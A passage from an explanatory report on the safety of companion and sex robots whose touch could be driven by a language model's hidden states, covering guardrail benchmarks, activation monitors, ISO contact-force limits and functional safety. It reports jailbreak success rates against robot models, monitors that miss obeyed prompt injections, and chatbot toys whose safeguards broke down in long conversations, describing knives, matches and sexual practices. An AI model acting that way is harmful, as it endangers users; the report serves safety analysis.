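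RoboGuard's result is harder to interpret because harm fell by 24 percentage points although RoboGuard intervened in only 18 percent of attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that asking for a new plan steers the robot away from harm even when RoboGuard misses the violation at first. But even if every intervention had prevented harm, about 6 points would remain unexplained. Chance differences between runs may account for some of this gap.

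Giving Llama Guard and EMBGuard the robot's camera image made them worse at stopping attacks. With the image, the share of attacks that Llama Guard's check on plans missed rose from 44 to 66 percent, though its false alarms fell from 22 to 12 percent. Wang and colleagues think ordinary household objects in the picture make a harmful instruction look innocent. The same could happen with touch, because a carer's hand on someone's shoulder looks much alike on camera whether or not that person wants it there.

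None of these tests measured force on a person. The benchmark judged harm from the final state of objects or from the list of actions. RuleGraph's robot has a "touch" skill, but the only condition for using it is that the robot is near the target. The plan would use the same word for a light touch and a crushing one. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* treats as separate questions whether an action is physically safe, whether it suits the context, and whether it respects what people want. A plan containing only the word "touch" omits most of the information a guardrail would need to answer any of them.

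### Which checks would cover direct coupling

What follows is reasoning from the designs, because no published experiment has tested these guardrails on a robot that takes touch commands from activations.

A check on requests would still stop an openly harmful one, since it runs before the model produces its first token. But many inputs that change the activations aren't harmful requests. "Hold me, I'm scared" is a reasonable thing to say to a companion robot, and it could raise an arousal reading that controls grip. Some deliberate attacks also contain nothing that sounds harmful. Taheri and colleagues mention an attack on a VLA in which text that need not refer to harm drove the robot's actions to a target the attacker had chosen, though the attack required access to the model's internals.

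A guardrail that checks plans would not work on designs like Emo-H2A, Liu and colleagues' robot face, because they never write a plan. They also lack the accidental protection other robots get when a plan fails to run, since every hidden state, however strange, yields a valid motor command. But an attacker would have less control, because raising or lowering a reading of the hidden state is much less precise than writing a sequence of movements.

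A filter on the reply would check the words but not the motor signal. It would probably also finish after the hand had started moving, unless the robot delayed its commands. The fastest classifiers in the guardrail benchmark added about 120 milliseconds per task, whereas Emo-H2A computes a motor command in under a millisecond, though on different hardware.

The robot's hand could move even when the model fully refuses a violent request. Emo-H2A's valence reading follows the scores for the next word, so it may drop just before the model writes "hurt" in "I won't hurt you", even though the sentence is a promise not to cause harm. If the robot's grip depended on that reading, the refusal could change the grip. The design does not return the motors to rest when the model refuses.

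Researchers could test this without touching anyone by connecting a model's arousal reading to a soft robotic hand that grips a padded force sensor. They could send the model matched harmful and harmless requests, judge each reply with a text filter, and record the grip force. The most informative replies would be flat and emotional refusals of the same request. They could also run one identical refusal through the model after a calm conversation and after a frightening one, so that only the hidden states differed. If the grip stayed near its resting force in every refusal, the concern would be misplaced, at least for that model. If the force varied widely among replies the filter had approved, the filter would offer little protection.

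A check on the numbers sent to the motors would work for this design as it does for others. RoboSafe and AgentSpec inspect named actions, so they would miss a change in grip. Taheri and colleagues describe VLSA, which corrects a VLA's commands when the robot is about to collide with something. That rule would have to change for a robot that is meant to touch things, and limits on force and motion would have to take over once the hand reached its target.

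### Monitoring the activations themselves

Defenders of direct coupling can reply that activations needn't be invisible. If software can read a hidden state to move a hand, it can also read it to stop one. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, offer the best evidence for this on robot models. They found a direction in the hidden states for each of many concepts, such as "bowl" or "gasoline", and had a language model rate how dangerous each concept is. During a task, their software estimates how strongly each concept is present and calculates a danger score:

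*s* = *w*₁|*z*₁| + *w*₂|*z*₂| + …

Here *z* is the strength of a harmful concept and *w* is its danger rating. If the score exceeds 0.85, the software cuts the strengths of up to eight of the riskiest concepts by 60 percent. Suppose "gasoline" has a strength of 0.7 and a rating of 1, while "stove" has a strength of 0.4 and a rating of 0.5. The score is (0.7 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.9, so the software cuts the strengths to 0.28 and 0.16 before the model chooses an action.

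On household tasks with an added hazard, this method reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 84.7 to 7.8 percent for OpenVLA and from 86.3 to 9.1 percent for π0.5. The success rate on harmless tasks fell by less than three percentage points. The method also worked against jailbreaks, though less consistently. It cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 73.83 to 6.30 percent and that of another from 50.30 to 19.50 percent.

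The method depends on having the right concepts. Harmful outcomes in another model fell from 73.4 to 10.9 percent with concepts from the same set of tasks, but only to 27.6 percent with concepts from a different set. Wen and colleagues say that their method can miss new kinds of hazard and doesn't directly handle unexpected physical contact. Gasoline is dangerous in most household tasks, but unwanted touch often involves only ordinary things, such as a hand and a shoulder. *GAVEL* (2026) describes rules that combine several concepts detected in activations, which might suit touch better. For example, a designer could stop the robot's hand when the activations indicate both touching and reluctance.

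In a directly coupled robot, editing activations could change the robot's grip. If the "gasoline" direction overlaps with the direction that controls grip, reducing it could also tighten or loosen the hand. It would be safer for the monitor to leave the activations alone and signal separate software to bring the hand to a safe state.

Monitors can also look much better in research than they would in use. Researchers often score them by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The refusal direction in *Behavior Beyond Text* scored between 0.76 and 0.86, so even the best result ranked the safe case above the unsafe one in about one pair in seven.

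A monitor can also score well overall and still miss the cases it is meant to catch. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that read a model's activations to predict whether it would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but when Gao set the alarm threshold to allow false alarms in at most 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the result as tentative. Two other monitors, which combined activations with the visible text, caught 64 and 72 percent of their targets at the same false-alarm limit.

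Repeated checks make false alarms accumulate. If each check has a false-alarm rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each check has a 5 percent false alarm rate, ten independent checks have a 40 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. A robot that checked every token of a hundred-token reply would raise one in more than 99 percent of replies. To keep that figure at 5 percent, the rate per token would have to be about one in 2,000. Neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states, so false alarms would affect fewer replies than this, but a robot that kept letting go of someone it was comforting for no reason could still hurt or upset them.

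Gao also points out that activations contain no information beyond the input that produced them. A good enough text checker could therefore predict the motor signal, though it might have to repeat most of the model's computation. This argument fails if someone has altered the activations by steering, because the motor signal then no longer depends on the text alone. A monitor placed before the alteration would miss it too, but one that reads the final motor command would detect its effect.

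## Companion robots at home and inputs the model was not tested on

Most of the inputs that make a home robot's readings inaccurate will come from ordinary use rather than from attackers. People will talk to a companion robot for hours, cry, mumble, act out fantasies and fall silent, and it is supposed to handle all of this. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and the conditions in which it is used. Such a shift is most dangerous in a machine that can move against someone, and the companion robots announced in 2026 vary widely in how much they can move.

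### What the new machines move and remember

RealDoll, an American maker of silicone sex dolls, is preparing robots that hold conversations. *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026) reports that 12 owners were testing the first ones in October and that the price will probably be between $21,000 and $24,000. The head turns, blinks and moves its lips as it speaks. The rest is essentially a doll, so the robot can't grip or push anyone, even if its software produces strange output. The head has no camera yet, though RealDoll is developing one.

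Owners can continue the conversation in a phone app with the same companion, which keeps its memory. Sue Ennis, RealDoll's president, told Fullerton that users' data stays on their own devices and that the company can read only a count of physical interactions. Owners will also be able to bring in a companion they already have on another chatbot. RealDoll can't test all of those personalities in advance, so some robots will receive inputs unlike those used in testing from the first day.

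According to Fullerton, the robots won't have sex until the owner has learned about consent, and some can give the lessons aloud. A robot with a passive body can presumably refuse only in words. A robot with moving arms would also have to check whether the owner wants to be touched, which no earlier lesson can establish.

Ennis presents attachment as a benefit and says owners can "build a relationship" with the robot. According to *RealDoll's Logan* (Fullerton, 2026), she also says that a doll's presence reduces anxiety and the stress hormone cortisol. That is a company's claim, not a trial result. Logan is a $6,999 doll with no AI or app. If Ennis is right that presence is enough, there is less reason to add movement driven by emotion.

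Outsiders have had trouble checking such products. Mozilla Foundation's *Realdoll X*, a 2021 privacy review of an earlier model, did not establish whether the doll had a camera or tracked its owner's location. There is no public evidence that the new robots' heads take their commands from a hidden state.

The Familiar, a bear-like robot the size of a small dog, can walk up to a person and start contact. Colin Angle, co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled it in May. *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots* (Crowe, 2026) describes a four-legged machine with 23 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), a touch-sensitive coat and no voice. Its software runs entirely on the robot. A small model interprets the owner's face, gestures and tone, then a separate "behavior engine", trained on thousands of short stories, chooses a response based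 on the situation, the robot's personality and its memory.

The division into a model and a behavior engine sounds closer to an affect label than to direct coupling. But neither Crowe nor Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, reports what the model passes to the behavior engine. It could be a word, a score or a list of activations.

The Familiar is meant to nuzzle people who are stressed and nudge people who have been staring at their phones. It should also back off when its owner is busy, but neither article explains how an owner could turn off nudges altogether. Ira Renfrew, another co-founder, told Banino that success means people become more connected to their lives, not more attached to the machine, and that the company doesn't profit from the time they spend with it. Angle told Crowe that he wants a "hyper-loyal" creature, which most people would struggle not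 to get attached to. Engadget's *One of iRobot's co-founders is now making weird little robot companions* describes a working prototype. The company plans to start selling in 2027 but hasn't announced the battery life or exact price.

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, launched its U1 humanoids in June 2026, for adults only. 三伏 (2026), in *第一批性爱机器人，满足了谁？* ("The first sex robots: whom have they satisfied?"), reports 13,361 orders before the launch. The company says the robots' emotion model recognises more than 20 subtle emotions. When someone speaks to a U1, its mouth moves and its head and neck turn slightly, but its fingers stay where a person bends them. The most expensive version, which costs up to 990,000 yuan, also has a moving body, which was jerky on stage. UBTECH thus sells an emotion model and a moving body in one product, but 三伏's account does not show that the emotion model controls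 the body.

Evas Doll, another Chinese company, sells a much simpler machine, a doll with six motors in its hips and knees. *Evas Doll Gives Its Sex Dolls Voice-Controlled Robot Legs* (Fullerton, 2026) explains that the owner says a wake word and then a command from a fixed list, such as "lift left leg". "That's enough" stops the movement and slowly lowers both legs. An engineer can test every command on the list, and the owner's mood doesn't affect any of them. A designer who lets a model choose the movements gives up both advantages.

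Even this machine could be hard to stop or move safely in an emergency. After a minute without a command, the owner has to wake the system again. Unless the stop phrase is an exception, someone lying under a raised leg would have to remember the wake word first. The joints go completely loose without power, so a raised leg would fall. A trapped person would push the legs by hand, which can damage the motors while the system is on.

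*Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L* (Fullerton, 2026) reports that Somnia Lab is recording actors to teach more than 100 sexual positions to a robot due in 2027. Recorded movements are also easy to test in advance, but they depend on the other body being where it was during the recording. None of these products offers bodily care. *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (Robohub, 2026) reports that the companion systems now being tested with older people can't wash or dress anyone or help them up after a fall.

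### From unfamiliar speech to the wrong emotion

A robot that turned conversation into touch would have to transcribe the person's speech, compute an emotion value from the language model's hidden states, and convert that value into movement. Different inputs would cause different steps to fail.

Silence can cause errors at the transcription step. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used transcription model, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38 percent were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented passages were more common in recordings with longer stretches without speech. Newer transcription models may make fewer such errors.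 But in a directly coupled robot, an invented sentence about violence could raise an arousal reading and tighten the robot's hand while the person sat quietly, and nobody in the room would know why.

Silence also leaves the controller without a new value, because a language model produces no new hidden states when it isn't reading or writing. The designer has to decide whether the hand then keeps its last setting or relaxes. If it keeps the setting, a grip set during a tense sentence would continue after the person fell asleep, but if it relaxes, it could drop an arm that the robot was holding up. The Familiar is meant to approach after a long quiet spell, which is sensible for someone stuck on a phone but unwelcome for someone who is grieving or ill.

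When a person with dementia has slurred or confused speech, the transcript may be wrong, and even a correct transcript may mislead the model. An 85-year-old who asks when her mother is coming may be frightened, or may be content and expecting a visit. Some bilingual people with dementia also slip back into their first language, so their speech may mix languages. Transcription software that expects English may force foreign words into English ones, and some words exist in both languages with different meanings, such as "Gift", which is German for poison. Liu and colleagues tested Chinese emotion directions only on single words, which gives little evidence about sentences that change language halfway.

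A camera might help, but perhaps least with the people who need care most. According to Robohub's article, a review of systems that detect emotion from faces found that they performed worst on older faces. Anger and neutral expressions were among those detected least reliably. A robot that mistakes an old man's resting face for sadness may come closer to comfort him, and may stay there if it then misses his anger.

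Crying usually contains no words to transcribe, so a robot that processes only text would miss it. One that also processes tone would probably register high arousal, but neither could distinguish grief from pain or relief. Even if the value read from the model's internal states were correct, the robot might make the wrong movement, because some people want to be held when they cry and others want to be left alone. That error would come from the last step, where the designer chose touch as the response to distress.

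In sexual role-play, the hardest failure occurs when the hidden state is converted into an emotion value. Because readings can follow a character, a scene with a frightened character may produce a fearful reading even though both partners are enjoying themselves. The opposite error, treating a real request to stop as part of the scene, is worse. "No, stop" can be identical as text whether it is a line in an agreed scene or a real request. People solve this with a safe word, which works because it has only one meaning. A robot could also have a safe phrase, with a separate program that listens for it and stops the movement without going through the language model. It would also need a stop button for people who can't speak clearly.

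### What happens when conversations run long

A long conversation can change the model's hidden states even if no single remark is unusual. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found the main direction along which a model's activations differ when it plays different characters. One end of that direction corresponds to the helpful assistant that developers train the model to be. In simulated conversations, three open models stayed near that end while helping with code but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. Companion robots will have many more therapy-like conversations than coding tools do.

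Drift would be a particular problem for an emotion readout with a fixed baseline. Suppose that after two hours of intimate talk, the hidden states have moved by 0.1 along an emotion direction for reasons unrelated to that emotion. Every reading is then 0.1 too high. If the robot adds 5 newtons of grip per unit, it grips with an extra half newton during every sentence, and a ten-minute calibration test would have missed the error. A baseline that follows the recent average would remove the drift, but it would also gradually hide a real rise in distress.

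Safety training can weaken over the same period. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade as a conversation grew. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, saw similar behaviour when it tested several children's toys with built-in chatbots for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The toys deflected many inappropriate questions at first, but their guardrails tended to break down in longer conversations. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices in detail, including some that the testers hadn't mentioned. OpenAI cut off the maker's access, and the maker withdrew the bear but later put it back on sale. In a follow-up that December, the group found that a talking toy rabbit also discussed sexual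 practices.

These tests are more than a year old, covered a handful of products and measured only speech. They are still relevant to adult companions because the teddy bear, rather than the tester, brought up new sexual practices. A user can ignore such a remark, but a robot hand driven by the same hidden states might act on the new subject before the user had answered. Some of the toys also expressed dismay when testers said they had to leave. If a robot were holding someone who said "I have to go", a reading of sadness from the model's hidden states could tighten its grip while the person was trying to leave.

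### Robot arms outside their test conditions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) don't use an emotion value, and their failures are easier to count because the arm either completes the task or doesn't. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested VLAs on LIBERO, the simulated household tasks used in several of the steering experiments, while varying seven factors, including the camera's position, the lighting, the arrangement of objects and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes reduced success rates from 95 percent to below 30 percent, and the models were most sensitive to the camera's position and the arm's starting pose.

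The height of a bed and the position of the person in it would change constantly. A robot trained on uniform recordings of someone lying on their back could fail as badly as the simulated arms did if the person has rolled over or the bed is a little higher than it was the day before.

Changes in wording had much less effect because, as Fei and colleagues found, the models tended to ignore the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a separate test, also changed the objects and instructions. Models that had succeeded more than 90 percent of the time fell to zero in its hardest setting. They kept reaching for an object after the researchers had replaced it with something irrelevant, and made the same movements when the instruction was gibberish. Slurred speech wouldn't affect such a robot, but the robot might also fail to respond to "stop".

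All of these results come from simulation, and models trained on more varied data should do better. But the problem still appeared in Wulff and Cangelosi's 2026 tests with altered instructions.

### When the robot's touch changes the next reading

When a robot touches someone, it affects its own input through a feedback loop. A squeeze changes how the person feels and therefore what they say, which changes the next emotion value and the next squeeze. Whether the effect fades or grows depends on both the person and the robot.

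Suppose a robot is holding someone's hand. It adds *k* = 5 newtons of grip for each unit of arousal above the resting level, and the software cuts readings off at 1. Each extra newton raises the arousal in the person's next remark by *g*. The next reading is then

*a*ₙ₊₁ = *r* × *a*ₙ, where *r* = *k* × *g*

The table follows two people startled by a noise, which produces a first reading of 0.2. A squeeze barely affects the first person (*g* = 0.1, so *r* = 0.5). The second dislikes being held tightly (*g* = 0.3, so *r* = 1.5). All the numbers are invented.

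| Turn | First person's reading | Extra grip (N) | Second person's reading | Extra grip (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

The loop settles when *r* is between −1 and 1 and grows when *r* is outside that range. The robot and its software are the same in both cases. A maker who tested only with people like the first would conclude that the design was stable.

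The readings can settle above their resting level. If something keeps frightening the first person and adds 0.2 at every turn, the readings go from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.35 and approach 0.2 / (1 − *r*) = 0.4, so the robot doubles the effect of the fright. With *r* at 0.9, the multiplier would be ten, and the grip would climb until it reached the cutoff.

An obvious remedy is to set *k* to −5, so that the robot loosens its grip when arousal rises, but this works for only some people. It works well for the first person. For the second, *r* becomes −1.5, and the readings swing from 0.2 to −0.3 to 0.45 as the robot lets go too far and then squeezes too hard. A third person might want to be held and become more upset when the robot lets go. For them *g* is also negative, so *r* is positive again, and with *g* at −0.3 the robot would keep letting go as they became more distressed. No single value of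 *k* suits all three, and the same person may respond like the first one day and like the third the next.

The model's memory makes the loop harder to stabilise. Earlier frightened remarks can carry over into its current hidden states, as bad news did in Claude. Suppose 60 percent of each reading carries over to the next turn. For the first person, *r* is then 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. With either effect alone, the reading would die away, but with both it grows by 10 percent a turn. After five more turns it has risen only from 0.2 to 0.32, which a tester could easily mistake for noise, but by the 17th it reaches the cutoff.

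People's heart rates rose when they held a robot that imitated fearful breathing, which is some evidence that touch affects the user. Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop with a robot whose touch depends on a language model. A maker could estimate *r* by randomly varying a gentle squeeze with volunteers and recording how the next reading changed. The estimate would apply only to people like the volunteers, in similar moods. It would be simpler to break the loop by not letting the emotion value affect grip force.

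The robot's memory creates a slower feedback loop. Stuff reports that the maker of one AI companion doll promises a bond that grows stronger as the robot adapts to its user's preferences. If a robot learns from the touches people accept, and people accept some of them only because it keeps trying, it will record tolerance as a preference and go a little further on its next attempt.

### Small error rates and expressive mistakes

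Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a month, it would have to fail no more than once in 300,000 movements.

The average also doesn't show when the mistakes occur. Suppose the robot makes 9,900 movements in familiar conditions, where it is 99.9 percent reliable, and 100 while someone is crying, confused or lying in an unusual position, where it is only 50 percent reliable. It would make about 10 mistakes in the familiar conditions and 50 in the others. Its overall reliability would be 99.4 percent, but more than four in five of its mistakes would occur in that 1 percent of movements.

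Most of these mistakes would be harmless in themselves, but people react to them. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Sometimes Pepper gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for others it stayed still. The team measured trust, how often people took the robot's advice, brain activity and oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding.

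Mistakes reduced trust and influence whether or not Pepper was expressive. But when the expressive robot made mistakes, people's oxytocin rose, and those with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the oxytocin reflected suspicion, not affection. This is a correlation in a small group, and the mistakes were conversational and involved no touch. Still, it is evidence against the hope that a warm manner will make people forgive a companion robot's errors.

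Wariness can protect people, because a suspicious person pulls their hand away sooner. Someone who can't move can only speak up, and their voice may sound tense. If the robot grips harder when the model's internal states show higher arousal, that tension raises the next reading, and the robot tightens its grip on a person who has just stopped trusting it.

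## Contact limits and the safety standard for personal care robots

A wrong emotion reading can tighten a robot's grip only as far as the rest of the machine allows. Engineers usually turn to safety standards to set that limit. The closest one for robots in the home is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Its standards are voluntary, but a machine that follows one recognised under EU law is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

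### What ISO 13482 asks of a maker

The 2014 edition concentrates on three types of robot: mobile servant robots, which travel around to fetch things or exchange information; physical assistant robots, such as wearable suits and powered walking aids, which add to a person's abilities; and person carriers, which transport people. *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, which BSI, Britain's standards body, wrote for consumers, gives examples that involve touching people, such as helping someone out of bed, into a bath or into their clothes, and combing their hair.

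ISO 13482's descriptions of its three types of personal care robot don't mention companionship or sex. But ISO's general definition covers any non-medical service robot whose actions contribute directly to people's quality of life, so a companion robot for adults could plausibly qualify. The standard doesn't apply to robot toys, medical devices, or industrial and military robots, among others, so it would no longer cover the same machine if its maker sold it as a toy.

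A maker first lists the hazards. ISO provides a list of typical ones, warns that it is incomplete, and tells makers to pay particular attention to wrong decisions by the robot, sudden movements by people and differences in users' physical condition. The maker then tries to eliminate each hazard through the robot's design, adds protective functions for what is left, and warns users about the rest. For a robot that strokes someone's arm, that could mean a motor too weak to bruise, then a sensor that cuts the force if it rises too high, then a warning in the manual. The order matters for direct coupling because a weak motor limits the force whatever the hidden state contains.

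Finally, the manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The acceptable level depends on the robot's use, and ISO gives the manufacturer a lot of discretion. It defines "allowed contact" as any touching that the manufacturer permits, without reference to the person being touched. If a robot caressed someone who had just turned away, that would still be allowed contact as long as the robot was designed to give that caress at that force.

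When the 2014 edition came out, ISO noted that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts. It hoped that later editions might include figures for children, older people and pregnant women. A manufacturer may use figures from other sources, most obviously the limits for factory robots, but must show that they are appropriate for its own robot.

### A second edition still awaiting approval

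ISO registered the final draft of the second edition for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026. Until the new edition is published, the 2014 edition remains current.

ISO's draft for comment, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers both professional and personal service robots. It drops the clauses on person carriers, expands those on wearable robots and adds requirements on cybersecurity and data privacy. It still excludes toys and medical devices, and still lets the manufacturer define allowed contact.

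The draft has separate headings for collisions and for contact during interaction, which is sensible for robots that are supposed to touch people. It also has headings for mental stress, force control and autonomous decisions. The most useful addition may be a binding annex on how reliable each safety function has to be, since all the annexes in the 2014 edition were only informative.

The standard is being revised partly because the first edition's requirements were too demanding. According to BSI's *Robotics*, a summary of the proposal, the people who wrote the 2014 edition had little experience of service robots in real use, and some of their requirements didn't fully reflect which parts makers could buy. The revision is meant to be more realistic and more specific to each type of robot. More realistic requirements could lead more makers to follow the standard, but they won't necessarily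 be stricter.

### Force limits for the face, chest and hand

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which work beside people in factories without a fence. The limits are meant to ensure that an accidental touch never goes beyond the onset of pain. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that ISO has since merged the specification's safety requirements into ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots.

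The specification sets a force limit and a pressure limit for each part of the body. Both apply to lasting contact, such as a hand caught between the robot and a table.

| Part of the body | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) | Limit for a brief bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | None given |
| Chest | 140 | 120 at the breastbone, 170 at the chest muscle | Double |
| Hand | 140 | 190 to 300, depending on the spot | Double |

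The brief-contact rule confuses even specialists. According to *Cobot Safety*, a guide for people who install these robots, about half the installations its writers see use 140 newtons as the limit for every kind of contact with the chest.

A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. Suppose it presses on someone's breastbone with 140 newtons. Through a fingertip of one square centimetre, the pressure is 140 N/cm², which is too high. Through a soft palm of 100 square centimetres, the pressure is only 1.4 N/cm², so the force limit is what restricts how hard the robot can press. Padding therefore can't make every force safe. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that a soft but strong push can overload the deeper tissue or knock someone over.

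DGUV recommends measuring contact with a fixed sensor backed by a spring that imitates the body part. The spring for the face compresses by one millimetre for every 75 newtons, and the one for the chest by one millimetre for every 25. Without the required rubber layer, which softens the contact further, a rigid robot would reach the limit for the face after pressing in by less than a millimetre, and the limit for the chest after about 5.6 millimetres. The distance readout tested on a vision-language-action model was off by 1.3 centimetres on average. If an error of that size made a rigid robot press that far into the chest, the force would be about 325 newtons, more than twice the limit. Real arms and bodies give way more than this, but the calculation shows why a robot can't rely on a position estimate alone when it touches someone.

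The factory limits are also far too high to use as targets for affectionate touch. The limit for the hand, 140 newtons, is the weight of about 14 kilograms. The robot arm that stroked people's backs in one study reviewed by Howcroft and colleagues used about 3 newtons. In the invented feedback loop between grip and arousal, the software let the grip rise by at most 5 newtons. If the robot had started with a light hold, a limiter set to the factory limit for the hand would never have activated.

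Factory guidance also reduces the danger in ways that don't carry over to the home. DGUV wants designers to keep contact to a minimum, exclude contact with the head by design and, if they can't fully prevent trapping, confine it to the arms and hands. The robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. But a robot that combs hair has to touch the head, and a robot that hugs someone has its arms around the chest. DGUV's guidance doesn't cover household and service robots, but they should still follow its rule that a trapped person must always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

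### How researchers measured the pain thresholds

The pressure limits come largely from one University of Mainz study, described in DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. Researchers pressed a small, angular plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the force and pressure at which pain began.

For each part of the body, ISO/TS 15066 sets the limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, so about three-quarters of the participants had started to feel pain at a lower pressure. For example, if four people had thresholds of 80, 100, 120 and 140 N/cm² and the limit were 120, a robot pressing at the limit would hurt three of them. That may be tolerable for a rare accident at work, but it seems unsuitable for a touch that someone receives every evening.

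The force limits came instead from a search of the medical literature and injury databases by Germany's accident insurers, which gave patchy results. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that has run three further studies of pain thresholds, notes that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are provisional because no complete set of verified limits was available. For impacts, the committee mostly multiplied the limits for lasting contact. Fraunhofer IFF's slides from the same year report that a literature search found only a few studies of impacts, too few to supply the missing limits.

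Even well-measured pain thresholds for healthy adults would be a poor guide for many people who might use a care or companion robot. An older person's skin can tear at a pressure that a younger person would barely notice. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may be injured without feeling pain, and someone with dementia may feel pain without being able to report it. Children have smaller bones and a smaller area over which to spread a force. ISO warns users to check that its older data on body dimensions and safety distances suit elderly people and children.

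Long contact is another problem, because the Mainz researchers raised the pressure until it hurt, which takes seconds. Pressure that causes no pain at first can still restrict blood flow enough to cause sores over hours. A robot that held someone's forearm all night could injure them while staying well below every limit in the table, so it would also need a limit on how long it presses on one spot.

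There is even less guidance for sexual contact. None of the 29 places is on the genitals, and the nearest is the pelvic bone. ISO's 2021 standard for sex toys, ISO 3533, covers the materials and design of products that touch the genitals or anus, and the information given to users. A sex robot's maker could apply it to the parts of the robot that touch those areas. But a robot could control the force, speed and duration of contact itself, unlike a hand-held toy moved by its owner, and limits for those would have to come from another source.

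ISO's draft *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025) sets more cautious limits. It covers both intentional and accidental contact and considers how often contact happens. For lasting contact at any frequency, it allows up to 22 newtons and 28 N/cm², and the same limits apply to every part of the body up to the shoulders. If the contact can happen to a person no more than once a day, the limits rise to 43 newtons and 54 N/cm². The 22-newton limit is less than a sixth of the factory limit for the chest.

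The draft is the better starting point for a robot that holds people, because repeated contact is the normal case. But it applies only to adults and excludes the head and neck, and its status is unsettled because ISO has referred it back to the committee. Work to replace the factory figures is also under way. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a project listing from Germany's standards body, gives June 2025 as the start of ISO 15066-1, which will cover biomechanical thresholds and data for physical contact with robots.

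### Why a language model can't easily be the safety function

A limit protects people only if something enforces it. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with how reliably protective functions work when needed. For a factory robot that shares space with people, DGUV asks for safety functions that meet a level called PL d and have a category 3 structure. PL d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Category 3 means a single fault must not disable the function, which usually requires two separate channels that check each other.

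With ordinary parts, engineers can estimate the failure rate from data on the components. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ, the channels check each other every *T* hours, and a fraction β of failures comes from a shared cause that disables both, the combined rate is roughly

λ² × *T* + β × λ

Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, the checks run every hour, and 2 percent of failures have a shared cause. The first term is one failure in 10 billion hours and the second is one in 5 million. The pair therefore meets PL d comfortably, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

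This makes running a language model twice a poor way to get a safe result. Two copies of the same model that read the same sentence will tend to make the same mistake, so β is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection. A different model might help, but models trained on similar text may share many errors.

The rate λ is hard to estimate for a language model. Laboratories can measure how relays wear out, but a language model fails on certain inputs, and nobody knows how often those inputs will occur in a particular home. For ordinary software, functional safety standards require a specification and a development process that lets engineers trace each requirement to the code and to a test. Training a language model produces billions of weights, and nobody can identify the ones that implement a requirement such as "never press harder than 10 newtons".

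A maker could try to measure the rate directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, it would need about 3 million hours of use without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months. But if the robots touch people for only half an hour a day, and only that time counts, they would need more than 16 years. An update to the model could change its behaviour enough that the maker would have to start the count again.

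Standards bodies have been cautious about AI in this role. IEC 61508, the parent standard for functional safety, advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. A 2024 technical report from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, is more open and discusses designs in which a conventional system supervises the AI. It sorts AI into three groups: systems that engineers can show to be safe using existing standards, systems that need additional methods, and systems for which no adequate methods exist yet. A large language model that sets grip force from its hidden states would be hard to place in the first group.

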